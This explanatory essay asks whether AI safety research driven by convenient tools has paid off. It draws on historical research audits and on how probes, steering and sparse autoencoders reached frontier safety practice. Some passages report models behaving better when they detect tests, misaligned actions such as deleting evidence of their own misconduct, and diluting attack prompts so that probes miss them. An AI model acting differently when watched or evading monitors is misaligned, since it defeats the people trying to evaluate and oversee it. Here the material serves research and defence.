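# What evidence could show whether tooling-driven AI safety research paid off

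## Tooling-driven research and what it means for it to pay off

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems pursue aims that nobody intended. Some of it is *tooling-driven*, meaning that researchers choose a question largely because an available tool, model or dataset makes it easy to study. In *problem-driven* research, they choose a question for its importance and only then ask whether tools for it exist. Critics say that convenience has pulled the field away from the problems that matter most. Defenders answer that research moves fastest where people can run an experiment and see whether it worked. The disagreement is partly about taste, but much of it depends on what became of the findings and what the same researchers would otherwise have done.

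### The tools

The most capable AI models at any given time, called frontier models, come from a few companies that mostly keep the trained parameters private. Parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how a model responds. Outside researchers can send a frontier model text and study its replies, and they can read its system card, the document in which the developer reports the model's capabilities and safety tests at release. They normally can't look inside the model, so for that work they use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Well-known examples include Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

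Researchers have also built other tools around the open models. Software libraries let a researcher read or change a model's internal activity while it runs. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes one such library, along with a shared service for models too large for most researchers' own machines. Evaluation frameworks, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, bundle safety tests that run on many models with little extra code. Researchers can also use interpretability models that others have already trained. The most common is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features that people can try to interpret. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the output of one block of the model from that block's input, also using a few active features.

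A released tool can greatly reduce the work needed to answer a research question. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a free collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family. It covers ten models, a base and a chat version at each size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with several autoencoders and transcoders for every layer. Making the collection required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Before the release, a student who wanted to know which internal features are active when a chat model refuses a request would have had to record the model's activity on a very large body of text and train the autoencoders, which at the larger sizes takes a well-funded laboratory. The student can now download the trained autoencoders or open a demonstration in a web browser.

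The question became easier to study but no more important. Google DeepMind's team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders, though it hopes the community will find them useful. It also says that ARENA, a training course for people entering the field, will move its material to the new collection. So newcomers got their easiest way yet into this research as the toolmakers were stepping back from it, which is close to what the critics fear. But Google DeepMind also credits the first Gemma Scope, from 2024, with enabling studies of why models hallucinate, how to uncover secrets that a model knows, and how to train safer models.

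### Placing a paper on the scale

Most papers fall somewhere between purely tooling-driven and purely problem-driven. A reader can judge where a paper falls from its stated motive, the tool's release date, and whether the study would have been feasible without the tool.

The stated motive is the easiest clue to whether a project was tooling-driven, and the least reliable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how Anthropic researchers used steering (adding or subtracting a direction in a model's internal activity) to suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested. The essay presents this work as its worked example of a focused project, one that starts from a safety goal and works down to an experiment. Much later, it reports that the work actually began when somebody wondered what would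 happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Both descriptions may be fair, but a reader who saw only the first would think the project more problem-driven than its history warrants.

Dates help more, because if nobody pursued a question until a tool appeared, and several groups took it up within months, the tool probably contributed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies whether language models plan ahead internally as they get larger, relies on transcoders that Hanna and colleagues released in 2025 for the Qwen 3 models. That order of events fits a tooling-driven explanation, but it would fit equally well if the same people had built the transcoders to study planning, so it also helps to check whether the toolmakers and tool users overlap.

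The best sign that a study was tooling-driven is that it would not have been feasible without the tool. Researchers often document this unintentionally in the appendix that lists models and licences. The appendix to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists eleven open-weight models from three developers and four collections of ready-trained transcoders, plus some transcoders that the researchers trained themselves. Such a broad comparison would have taken far more work without other people's transcoders. The question itself also depends on transcoders existing, because the paper is about whether their features are often just the model's own neurons. That puts the paper far towards the tooling-driven end of the scale. Its place there doesn't measure its value, and it is useful because it checks a tool that many other studies depend on.

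Some projects can't be clearly classified as problem-driven or tooling-driven. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whose work the Google DeepMind team supervised, set out to study hallucination, a real problem, with sparse autoencoders, a convenient tool. They stumbled on features that seemed to track whether the model knew any facts about a named person or thing. Steering with those features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or claim not to know something it did. Although the project began with a problem, the team now thinks it mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders are good for discovery than for its insight into hallucination.

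### The streetlight argument and the traction reply

The best-known statement of the critics' case is *The Field of AI Alignment*, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth published in December 2024. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Wentworth opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

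The argument is about how a field selects what people work on. In its example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence available to humans misleads them. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces modest, tangible outputs, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Outputs are easier to measure than effects on humanity's survival, so when this happens across a field, most people end up working on tractable questions, whether or not those questions matter. Wentworth adds a psychological mechanism, in which a researcher glimpses the hardest part of a problem,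 sees no way to start on it after a few seconds, flinches back to something easier, and then justifies the switch.

Wentworth says the selection model leaves open whether the easy things are also the right things. The essay assumes they mostly aren't and links to arguments for that elsewhere. The model also covers more than tools, which are only one of the things that make a question easy. Bob's work, for example, doesn't depend on any downloadable tool. Nor does the essay support a verdict on sparse autoencoders, because in the discussion below *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth largely exempts interpretability, the area that relies most on shared tools. He thinks 90% of it is poor, but he sees no very bad selection pressures there and says it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as we seem to have.

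The reply is that research needs traction to make progress. The Google DeepMind team argues that research with feedback loops makes faster progress per unit of effort than research without them, even if powerful AI is twenty years off, because long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps. They write that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark". They recommend proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals on future ones. A group with a proxy task can discover within weeks that an idea has failed. One commenter on Wentworth's essay made the same complaint about theorists, whose mathematics can grow for years without any sign that it leads to something usable.

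Another commenter there drew a parallel with the history of AI. Sceptics long dismissed neural language models as shallow pattern-matching that did not address the true problem of intelligence, but scaling up those models turned out to be major progress. Wentworth accepted that progress on a hard problem need not look like a direct attack on it. As a test, he proposed asking whether the work would still matter once researchers had solved the rest of the problem, given everything that would change along the way. The test is reasonable, but nobody can run it yet. Potts (2025), who works in interpretability, warns against dismissing whole research areas in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* and lists cases where interpretability work led to improvements.

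Google DeepMind's own history complicates its defence of traction. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activity and how few features it needed to do so. Results improved, so the team had plenty of traction, but on a measure that came with the tool. It now says it made significant tactical errors, could not tell what the improvement meant, and would have moved much faster with proxy tasks. It also recommends against settings as artificial as GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, unless a project has an unusually convincing link to a safety goal.

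The two sides are therefore closer than their rhetoric suggests. Both think a field can fool itself with easy results, but they disagree about whether success on a well-chosen task today predicts success on the systems that matter later. Google DeepMind thinks it often does, but gives an example of how the prediction could fail. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a different objection, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and inviting readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. If that is right, it also raises a difficulty for problem-driven research, which depends on somebody judging importance in advance.

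### Three claims

People who argue about the streetlight tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The *attention claim* is that tools changed what researchers worked on. Counts of papers can help test it, especially counts from before and after a tool's release. *NNsight and NDIF* made an early count of this kind, examining 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored under 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, even though more capable open-weight models were already available. The figure is from 2024, and the models have changed since. It shows a preference for small models but not the cause, since small models are cheaper to run and also have better tool support.

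The *use claim* is that people use the resulting findings to make real systems safer. Evidence on this claim comes from system cards and company practice, but adoption by a company is an imperfect sign of value. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who consults two safety thinkers and endorses the one whose view is compatible with racing ahead. A company may similarly adopt a method because it is cheap or looks good in a system card.

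The *comparison claim* is that the alternative would have done worse. The Google DeepMind team denies a version of this claim when it concludes that sparse autoencoders were not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. The team's judgement is informed, and its members had some reason to reach the opposite one, but nobody can observe what the same researchers would have achieved in 2024 if they had worked on something else.

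None of the three implies another. Tools could have drawn in hundreds of researchers whose findings every large company now uses, and those researchers might still have done more good elsewhere. It could also be that nobody used the findings, but the alternative would have produced nothing either, which is roughly what happened to Alice.

### Payoff as a difference

The comparison claim is the one that decides whether research paid off, and a short formula makes its demands plain:

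P = B(R) − B(A)

R is the research that people actually carried out. A is the best alternative use of the same people, money, computing power and time. B is the safety benefit of whatever is in the brackets, minus any harm, so it can be negative. P is the payoff. In made-up units, if a line of work has a benefit of 3 and the best alternative would have had a benefit of 5, the payoff is −2, even though the work did some good.

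Whether tooling-driven research pays off depends largely on whose effort is counted. A student who downloads Gemma Scope 2 may spend a few months on a paper, but the programme's total effort also includes the staff time and compute used to train the trillion parameters. A single paper can therefore justify the student's effort even if the programme's results don't justify the total.

Holding the people fixed weakens the critics' case in particular. Wentworth argues that most newcomers lack the technical background to make any progress on the core problems, which he thinks requires roughly the level of a physics postdoc. If so, those newcomers would have achieved little on the hard problems, and B(A) for their working hours may be small. Wentworth proposes recruiting different people. That is an argument about where money should go, and it can be correct even if most people working on easier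 problems are doing the best they can.

The best alternative is also a demanding standard, because people who leave a project rarely move to the best possible next one. Studies can at most estimate what researchers would probably have done instead. Since the probable alternative is never better than the best one, such an estimate sets an upper limit on P. A negative result would therefore be strong evidence that the research didn't pay off, but critics could still be right if the result were positive.

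### Casper's ladder

B(R) still needs some kind of measure. Stephen Casper, a researcher who has long complained that interpretability tools struggle to be useful, offered a rough one in 2024, when he sorted safety-oriented interpretability work into five tiers of rigour:

1. Pontification: researchers declare that they have interpreted a model, by definition or by looking at results and asserting a hypothesis.
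2. Basic science: they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction holds.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstration: they accomplish a useful type of task, but in a toy, cherry-picked or convenient setting.
4. Useful engineering: they show convincingly that the tool does a useful task better than other machine-learning techniques, or does one that nothing else can.
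5. Net safety benefit: they show that the tool is competitive and also reduces risk more than it advances AI capabilities.

At the time, Casper placed the best recent work on the third rung. He thought the field had barely reached the fourth, with a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues that extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players, and he saw nothing on the fifth. Anthropic has since produced a stronger candidate for the fourth rung by steering a model to suppress its awareness of being tested, as part of a pre-release audit.

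The attention claim requires no evidence from the ladder, since researchers can crowd into work that never gets past the first rung. The use claim requires the fourth rung if it means more than adoption, because an engineer cannot learn from a demonstration in a setting chosen to suit the method whether to prefer it to the baseline, the simplest rival method. Defenders who say the research paid off need the fifth rung, but a net safety benefit shows only that B(R) is above zero. They must also show that B(R) exceeds B(A), which the ladder does not measure.

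Critics could be right even if the research reached every rung. Their case is much easier to make, though, if a large and expensive body of work stays below the fourth, because almost any alternative with a modest benefit would then beat it. A low rung is stronger evidence against a method that hundreds of people have worked on for years than against one that appeared last spring, and later engineering may depend on basic science that is now on the second rung.

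## How other sciences traced results back to the research behind them

Funders were arguing about whether research leads to practical benefits long before AI safety existed. In the 1960s and 1970s, American defence officials, a science agency and two physicians each tried to answer the question with counts from retrospective audits, which trace links between past research findings and later practice.

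An audit of this kind has five steps. The auditors choose a starting point, either practices in use or past findings. They set a time window for how far back or forward to look. They identify the events in that window that contributed, usually by reading papers and interviewing the people involved. Judges then code the events, for example as basic or applied research, and the auditors count the events in each category. The result is normally a percentage, and every choice made before the counting can change it substantially.

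An audit's starting point also determines what it can show. *Backward tracing* starts from a practice in use and looks for the research behind it, which can show what a success depended on. *Forward tracing* follows a fixed set of past findings, including those that failed, and can show how often a given kind of research succeeds. In 2003, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced about 100 promising basic-science papers forward towards clinical use. The older and more famous audits all used backward tracing, although a funder deciding what to support next would usually rather know the success rate.

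### From weapons to research events

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how the US Defense Department audited what it had gained from the about $10 billion it spent on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. The audit covered 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris submarine missile, two sea mines, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Project staff picked the systems to balance types of equipment and, where possible, chose ones with a comparable predecessor.

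A team of experienced scientists and engineers, mostly the department's own, had about three months for each system. They looked for anything in the new system that its predecessor had not used, asked the engineers where it had come from, and traced it back through documents and people until they reached whoever had the idea. They recorded "events", each made up of a novel idea and the scientific or engineering work that first tested it. In one event behind the navigation satellite, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory showed in 1957 that they could work out a satellite's whole orbit from the changing frequency of its radio signal during a single pass overhead.

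The teams documented 710 events, which the office thought was between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search might have found. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Of the science events, 98% came from people working on a recognised problem. According to Chalmers Sherwin, the defence official who had overseen the project, 0.3% of all the events, or about two, came from undirected science, meaning research that no practical problem had prompted.

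In more than 85% of the technology events, a group working on an application had already defined the problem. This is weaker support for critics of tooling-driven research than it first appears, because a team that traces backward from weapons, which engineers build to meet requirements, will tend to find research that met requirements. "Directed" research is also not quite the same as problem-driven research. A laboratory may take on a sponsor's problem because it already owns the right equipment, and a curious physicist may pick a question for its importance. The percentages therefore can't be carried over to AI safety, though an audit of AI safety research could probably go wrong in the same ways.

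Judging the return on a type of research also requires comparing its share of the successes with its share of the funding. Undirected science's 0.3% of the events would have been an average return if it had received 0.3% of the money. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering made this comparison between types of organisation. Universities, industry and military laboratories had each produced a share of the events within a few percentage points of their share of the funds, and the office concluded that none was significantly more efficient than the others. This is a sensible way to correct a backward audit, but it needs good spending records.

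### Why two audits disagreed

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, responded by commissioning its own audit from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid so that chemists can study them. *TRACES* sorted the events behind them into non-mission (undirected) research, mission-oriented research, and development and application, and classed about 70% as non-mission research. Within a few years, two government audits had put undirected research's share of the important events at 0.3% and about 70%.

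The usual explanation is that the two studies looked back over different lengths of time. Hindsight counted only events after 1945. The Hound Dog, an air-launched missile on its list, was essentially complete by 1959, so the tracing for that missile could reach back 14 years at most. By the office's own figures, directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more, so the Hound Dog's count could not have included research with that long a lag. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Its tracing of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with commercial computers in the early 1950s. Across the five innovations it traced, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the product appeared.

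A rough check using the TRACES figures suggests that the short window lowers the non-mission share a good deal, but can't explain a drop from 70% to 0.3%. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of its non-mission events had already happened, but only 38% of its mission-oriented ones. If 70 of 100 events are non-mission, excluding everything more than 20 years old leaves 21 of them. If the other 30 events all followed the mission-oriented pattern, about 19 would remain, and the non-mission share would be 53%. If all 30 remained, it would be 41%. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year window would leave the share at 26% or more.

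Project Hindsight's choice of cases must also have affected its findings. The study examined improvements to existing kinds of weapon and counted only what the predecessor lacked. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 summary in *Science*, compared new systems with ones in use 10 to 20 years earlier. Only 10% of the innovations behind the improvement had existed when engineers designed the older system. The count therefore left out knowledge that both generations shared, including most of established physics. The defence office acknowledged that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law would far outnumber the recent events it had counted.

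TRACES leaned the opposite way from Hindsight. Its researchers chose five civilian innovations for their major importance and stopped each tracing when the product first appeared, before years of engineering refinement. Hindsight's teams kept counting events during engineering development, and 60% of the events behind the Minuteman II missile came after that development had started. Neither choice was a mistake, since an official who wants to improve a missile should expect a different answer from one who wants to know where new kinds of product come from. But either official would be wrong to quote a percentage as the value of basic research in general.

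The two groups also coded events by different rules. Hindsight counted research as undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by a mission-oriented agency. The office called its definitions arbitrary and said they described only the ends of a spectrum. TRACES counted research as non-mission if researchers did it to gain knowledge without special regard for its application, and as mission-oriented only if they had a specific application in view. For example, a physicist in a defence programme might study impurities in semiconductors because engineers keep having trouble with them, but have no particular device in mind. Hindsight's judges would probably have coded this work as directed, while a TRACES judge could reasonably have coded it as non-mission. Each of the five TRACES teams also classified the events for its own innovation, so their standards could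 have differed.

Another weakness of counting is that it gives every event the same weight, so a percentage doesn't show how much any one event mattered. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way to reach an engineering goal. One was the thermal battery, and the other was the transistor and its solid-state relatives, which changed almost every electronic system on the list. Where undirected research had contributed to a weapon, the office judged its value to be comparatively great.

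Each audit favoured the research its sponsor had paid for. More than 85% of the new science and technology in the weapons Hindsight studied came from work the Defense Department had financed. I see no need to suspect dishonesty, since the choice of time window, cases and coding categories would be enough to produce this pattern.

 

The MINUTEMAN II team described a subtler bias towards organisations that kept good files and wanted the credit, because their contributions were easier to trace. Contractors had a commercial reason to report their contributions, while government laboratories had often lost the staff and the records.

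### An audit that others could not repeat

Hindsight's staff had two teams trace the Mark 46 torpedo separately to test whether they would reach the same answer. One team found almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's events. The two teams' breakdowns by funding source, type of organisation and cost were essentially the same.

That agreement is only partly reassuring, because the office also estimated that the longer list held less than 70% of the events that were there to find. If the shorter list had been a random sample of those events, the longer list should have contained less than 70% of it too. The overlap of 90% suggests that both teams found the same conspicuous events and missed the same obscure ones, which can happen when teams have the same training and contacts.

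The best-known medical audit is a 1976 study in *Science* by the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps. They identified the articles they judged essential to advances in heart and lung medicine and classified the research in each. By their count, 62% of these articles reported basic research, and 41% were not clinically oriented at the time. Basic research with no clinical aim therefore made up at most 41% of the articles, so citing the 62% figure as the share that came from pure curiosity overstates it.

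Funders often cited Comroe and Dripps's study, and many readers took it as a reason to fund laboratory work, according to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003). Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, had already called the study unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones.

Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, took up that challenge with work that had reached the press by 2003. They tried to repeat the method on neonatal intensive care, the treatment of very ill or premature newborns, and concluded that the study as reported was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". They then designed a replacement, using a Delphi survey, which questions experts in several rounds, to identify the five most important advances and bibliographic databases to find the research behind them. At a lag of about 17 years, between 2%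 and 21% of that research was basic.

Grant and colleagues rightly warn against reading too much into their own figures. They studied a different branch of medicine and found their papers in a different way, so their low percentage doesn't prove that the true figure for heart and lung medicine was low. Their failure to repeat Comroe and Dripps's method casts more doubt on the 62% figure. If a second team can't follow the procedure, nobody can tell how much of that figure reflects medicine and how much reflects the judgement of two physicians. The British research councils' spending on basic research rose from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99. Grant and colleagues think it would be difficult to hold Comroe and Dripps directly responsible for that increase, but they consider the study too weak to justify it.

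### The same findings traced in both directions

All of these audits began with something that worked, as did a smaller successor to Hindsight. It examined the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, all of which the US Army was using. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) drew lessons about managing research from that study.

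The original Hindsight office considered studying failures but decided that it could not define them. The Navaho missile, for example, never became operational, yet it was one of the richest sources of technology for other weapons. Disproving a hypothesis can also be as useful as confirming one. The office suggested that perhaps only inconclusive research counts as failure, but it thought its teams could not tell inconclusive work from unfinished work.

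Suppose a new tool leads to 40 findings, and ten years later AI companies use four of them. Suppose also that a separate programme produced five findings without the tool, and the companies use one of them. The companies have five safety practices in all, and each grew out of one of the five findings in use.

| | Findings | In use after ten years | Success rate | Share of the five practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
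| Research with the tool | 40 | 4 | 10% | 80% |
| Separate programme | 5 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

An auditor who traces backward from the five practices will report that four of them rest on research done with the tool, while one who traces forward from that research will report that 90% of it went unused and that the separate programme did twice as well. Both reports are accurate, but the forward comparison is fragile because the separate programme had only one success, and its rate would have been zero without it.

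Accounting for the work behind each finding could reverse the ranking again. If a finding made with the tool took a quarter of the work, the 40 findings took as much work as ten of the others. The tool's research then produced four used findings for ten units of work, compared with one for five units, or twice as many per unit. Measuring the benefit would also require knowing how much good each practice does and what the same people would otherwise have achieved. Researchers who choose easier problems may also have a higher success rate whatever tools they use.

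Forward tracing can also mislead. After three years, companies had adopted only one of the 40 findings, so if the auditors had stopped then, the success rate would have been 2.5%. A finding that steered everybody away from a dead end would count as unused. The auditors must also decide what "in use" means, and coders can disagree about that just as much as they do about the line between basic and applied research.

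### Rules for a fairer audit

The first safeguard is to choose the sample before anyone looks up the outcomes. A backward audit would list every practice of a defined kind, including the dull ones, because five innovations chosen for their importance can't show what research led to the less important ones. A forward audit would take every paper from certain years that meets a written criterion, or a random sample of those papers.

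Forward audits need to keep failures in the sample and give them more than one label. An auditor could distinguish findings that nobody tried, findings that somebody tried and dropped, findings that later work contradicted, and findings that contributed to other research but never reached practice themselves. The last label would let an auditor record a case like the Navaho without calling it a success or a waste.

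Coders should work blind wherever possible. Someone judging whether an 1895 study of crystals was basic research shouldn't know that it led to computer memory, or who is paying for the audit. Experts will recognise famous papers anyway, so they should mark the ones they recognise, and the auditors can check whether excluding those changes the result.

At least two people should code each item independently, and the auditors should report how far they agreed beyond what chance would produce. Raw agreement flatters them. If two coders each label 70% of papers as basic, they will agree on 58% of papers even when they assign the labels at random, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

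κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 80% agreement in this case gives (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The coders have achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. High agreement would still not show that the categories were the right ones, which is why the definitions need to appear alongside the score.

Finally, auditors should publish results for several time windows, such as ten, 20 and 30 years, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the window. AI safety is too young for the longer windows. Google DeepMind released its first Gemma Scope collection in 2024. If the lag were nine years, the median for Hindsight's directed basic research, a typical use of the collection would come in 2033. Companies can adopt a method much faster than an air force can field a missile, so the real lag may be far shorter.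 Until someone measures it, a forward audit should report recent findings separately and not count them as failures.

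## Tracing interpretability findings into frontier safety practice

AI companies now publish enough about their safety work to support a small audit of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The audit here starts from company documents published between late 2025 and mid-2026 and goes back to the research behind four methods: probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. It also includes three pieces of problem-driven research for comparison. Like Project Hindsight, the audit works backward from what is in use, so it will reveal successes more easily than failures.

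The audit records where each method came from, how much shared tools shaped it, and where a developer used it on a frontier model. It also grades each use. *Mentioned* means the developer only referred to a finding, and *run* means it ran the method on its own model and reported the result. The top grade, *changed a decision*, requires the developer to say that it did something differently because of the method, such as switching on a safeguard or correcting the model's training.

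Most of the documents are system cards, which suit an audit because they are dated, describe particular tests and sometimes report tests that failed. Their weakness is that each company writes its own card and decides what to include.

All four methods work on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it converts text into before replying. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to brain activity, which also carries information that an observer can't read directly.

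### Probes that screen requests to Gemini

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Researchers collect labelled prompts, for example harmful and harmless ones, record the model's activations on each, and train the classifier to predict the label. The simplest version gives every token (a word or part of a word) the score w · x, where x is the list of activations at that token and w is a list of learned weights. It averages the scores over the prompt, adds a constant, and flags the prompt if the result is above a threshold.

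Probes came from academic research that had little to do with AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of probes to studies from about 2015 to 2017 that tested whether facts such as sentence length or a word's grammatical role could be recovered from a network's activations.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind turned the technique into a safeguard against people who want help with cyberattacks. The baseline was to have another language model judge each prompt, which works well but can double the cost of serving a request if the judge is as capable as the model it monitors. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations the model already computes. The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did as judges, at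 less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Probes that the team had trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging scores across tokens can cause this. Suppose, for illustration, that the 20 tokens of an attack score +10 each and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt the average is +1.2, and the probe flags it. If the attacker buries the same 20 tokens in a document of 10,000, the average falls to about −0.98 and the probe misses the attack. Training on long prompts would have helped, but it raised training costs more than tenfold. The team instead designed probes that look for the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens, so that harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score.

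The team also combined probes with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system accepts the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to Flash. With Flash judging only 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars are wide.

Kramár and colleagues say that these findings informed the probes now running in the public versions of Gemini, so this case gets the top grade. It is also the best-supported entry in the audit, because the researchers compared the method with a serious baseline on a frontier model before the company adopted it. However, the probes still don't significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who keep adapting their prompts until one works.

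### Steering against test awareness

Steering changes the activations where a probe only reads them. A common way to make a steering vector is to write two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract the activations:

v = a(test prompt) − a(ordinary prompt)

In one of Anthropic's pairs, the test prompt described the assistant as an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the ordinary prompt described it as an AI having a conversation with a user. To make the model less likely to treat a scenario as a test, researchers subtract a multiple of v from its activations at every token. The subtraction has no effect if the multiple is too small and produces nonsense if it is too large.

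The best-known use is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Before releasing the model, Anthropic noticed that as training went on, the model remarked more and more often that a scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well because the scenarios looked fake, its excellent scores were weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something wrong, such as delete evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, the model commented on being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and took a misaligned action in none. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, of which ten were features from a sparse autoencoder and four were differences between prompts. Suppressing any of them reduced the comments about testing. The most effective raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9%, but most produced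 a rate between 1% and 5%, or no misaligned actions at all. The model also took no misaligned actions when the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength, so the effect probably depended on which directions were suppressed and not only on the size of the disturbance.

The commonly quoted figure of about 8% is therefore the largest of 14 results, and because it comes from 100 scenarios, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 15%. Steering had less effect on other sets of scenarios. It raised misaligned actions from zero to one or a few in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and left them at zero in a set about financial crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 main scenarios without steering. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained some, but not all, of the newer model's improvement. The company also could not rule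 out that some vectors mixed test awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would have weakened both.

Outside testers had the same suspicion without looking inside the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Steering added a valuable, if rough, estimate of the effect's size. Anthropic's account of the audit calls for more realistic tests and for audits of model internals to become standard. It does not say that the result altered the model's training or release, so this report grades the case as "run".

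Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, and again on Claude Opus 4.6 in that model's *System Card* (2026). Suppressing one vector in Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mostly by making the model more likely to cooperate with misuse. The rate stayed below that of an unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that the internals of the later Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

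The Opus 4.6 experiment also contains the audit's most direct link to outside research on open-weight models. Hua and colleagues studied test awareness in such a model in 2025, and within months Anthropic was using prompts from their paper to build two of its vectors for a frontier model. But the vector with the moderate effect came from the testing-versus-conversation pair that Anthropic had already used on Sonnet 4.5, and the two built from borrowed prompts had much weaker effects. Someone who searched the card for citations would record a success for open-model research and could easily miss this difference.

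### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Researchers have put far more effort into sparse autoencoders than steering with a pair of prompts ever required. The method approximates a list of activations x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each direction d is a feature, each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. There may be many thousands of features, but training pushes almost all f values to zero for any given token. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "fake or suspicious content". Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. By mid-2024, researchers had scaled it up to language models with billions of parameters.

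Google DeepMind found that restricting a probe to a few of these meaningful features mostly did not make it work better on unfamiliar data. The team had expected an improvement because an ordinary probe can use anything in the activations, including quirks of its training examples that won't appear elsewhere, and a restricted probe should have less room to learn such quirks. The team also got poor results when it tried to use sparse autoencoders for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

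This failure deserves a lot of weight because the team had invested heavily in the method, made a falsifiable prediction, and compared it with an existing technique that needs few resources. The team stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders in 2025 largely because of such tests. The results don't rule out that some sparse probe could do better, but they are strong evidence against justifying the method by its usefulness for detecting a known problem.

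The decision was part of a wider change that the team calls a pragmatic turn. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks more or less completely, but was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as signs of scheming and awareness of being tested. The team now starts with a safety problem and tries the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. It designs something more complicated only when those fail. It still regards complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but wants supporters of that approach to judge it by results on tasks.

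Google DeepMind also cites the Sonnet 4.5 audit as evidence against sparse autoencoders, because the best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts. But Anthropic reports that in longer simulated conversations, two vectors stood out for causing several kinds of worrying behaviour, and one of them was an autoencoder feature. Sparse autoencoders had also helped direct the audit towards test awareness. When the researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one, features for fake, fictional and machine-generated text were among those whose activity had grown most on the misalignment tests. However, the model had also made remarks about testing, so the auditors would probably have investigated the problem without the features.

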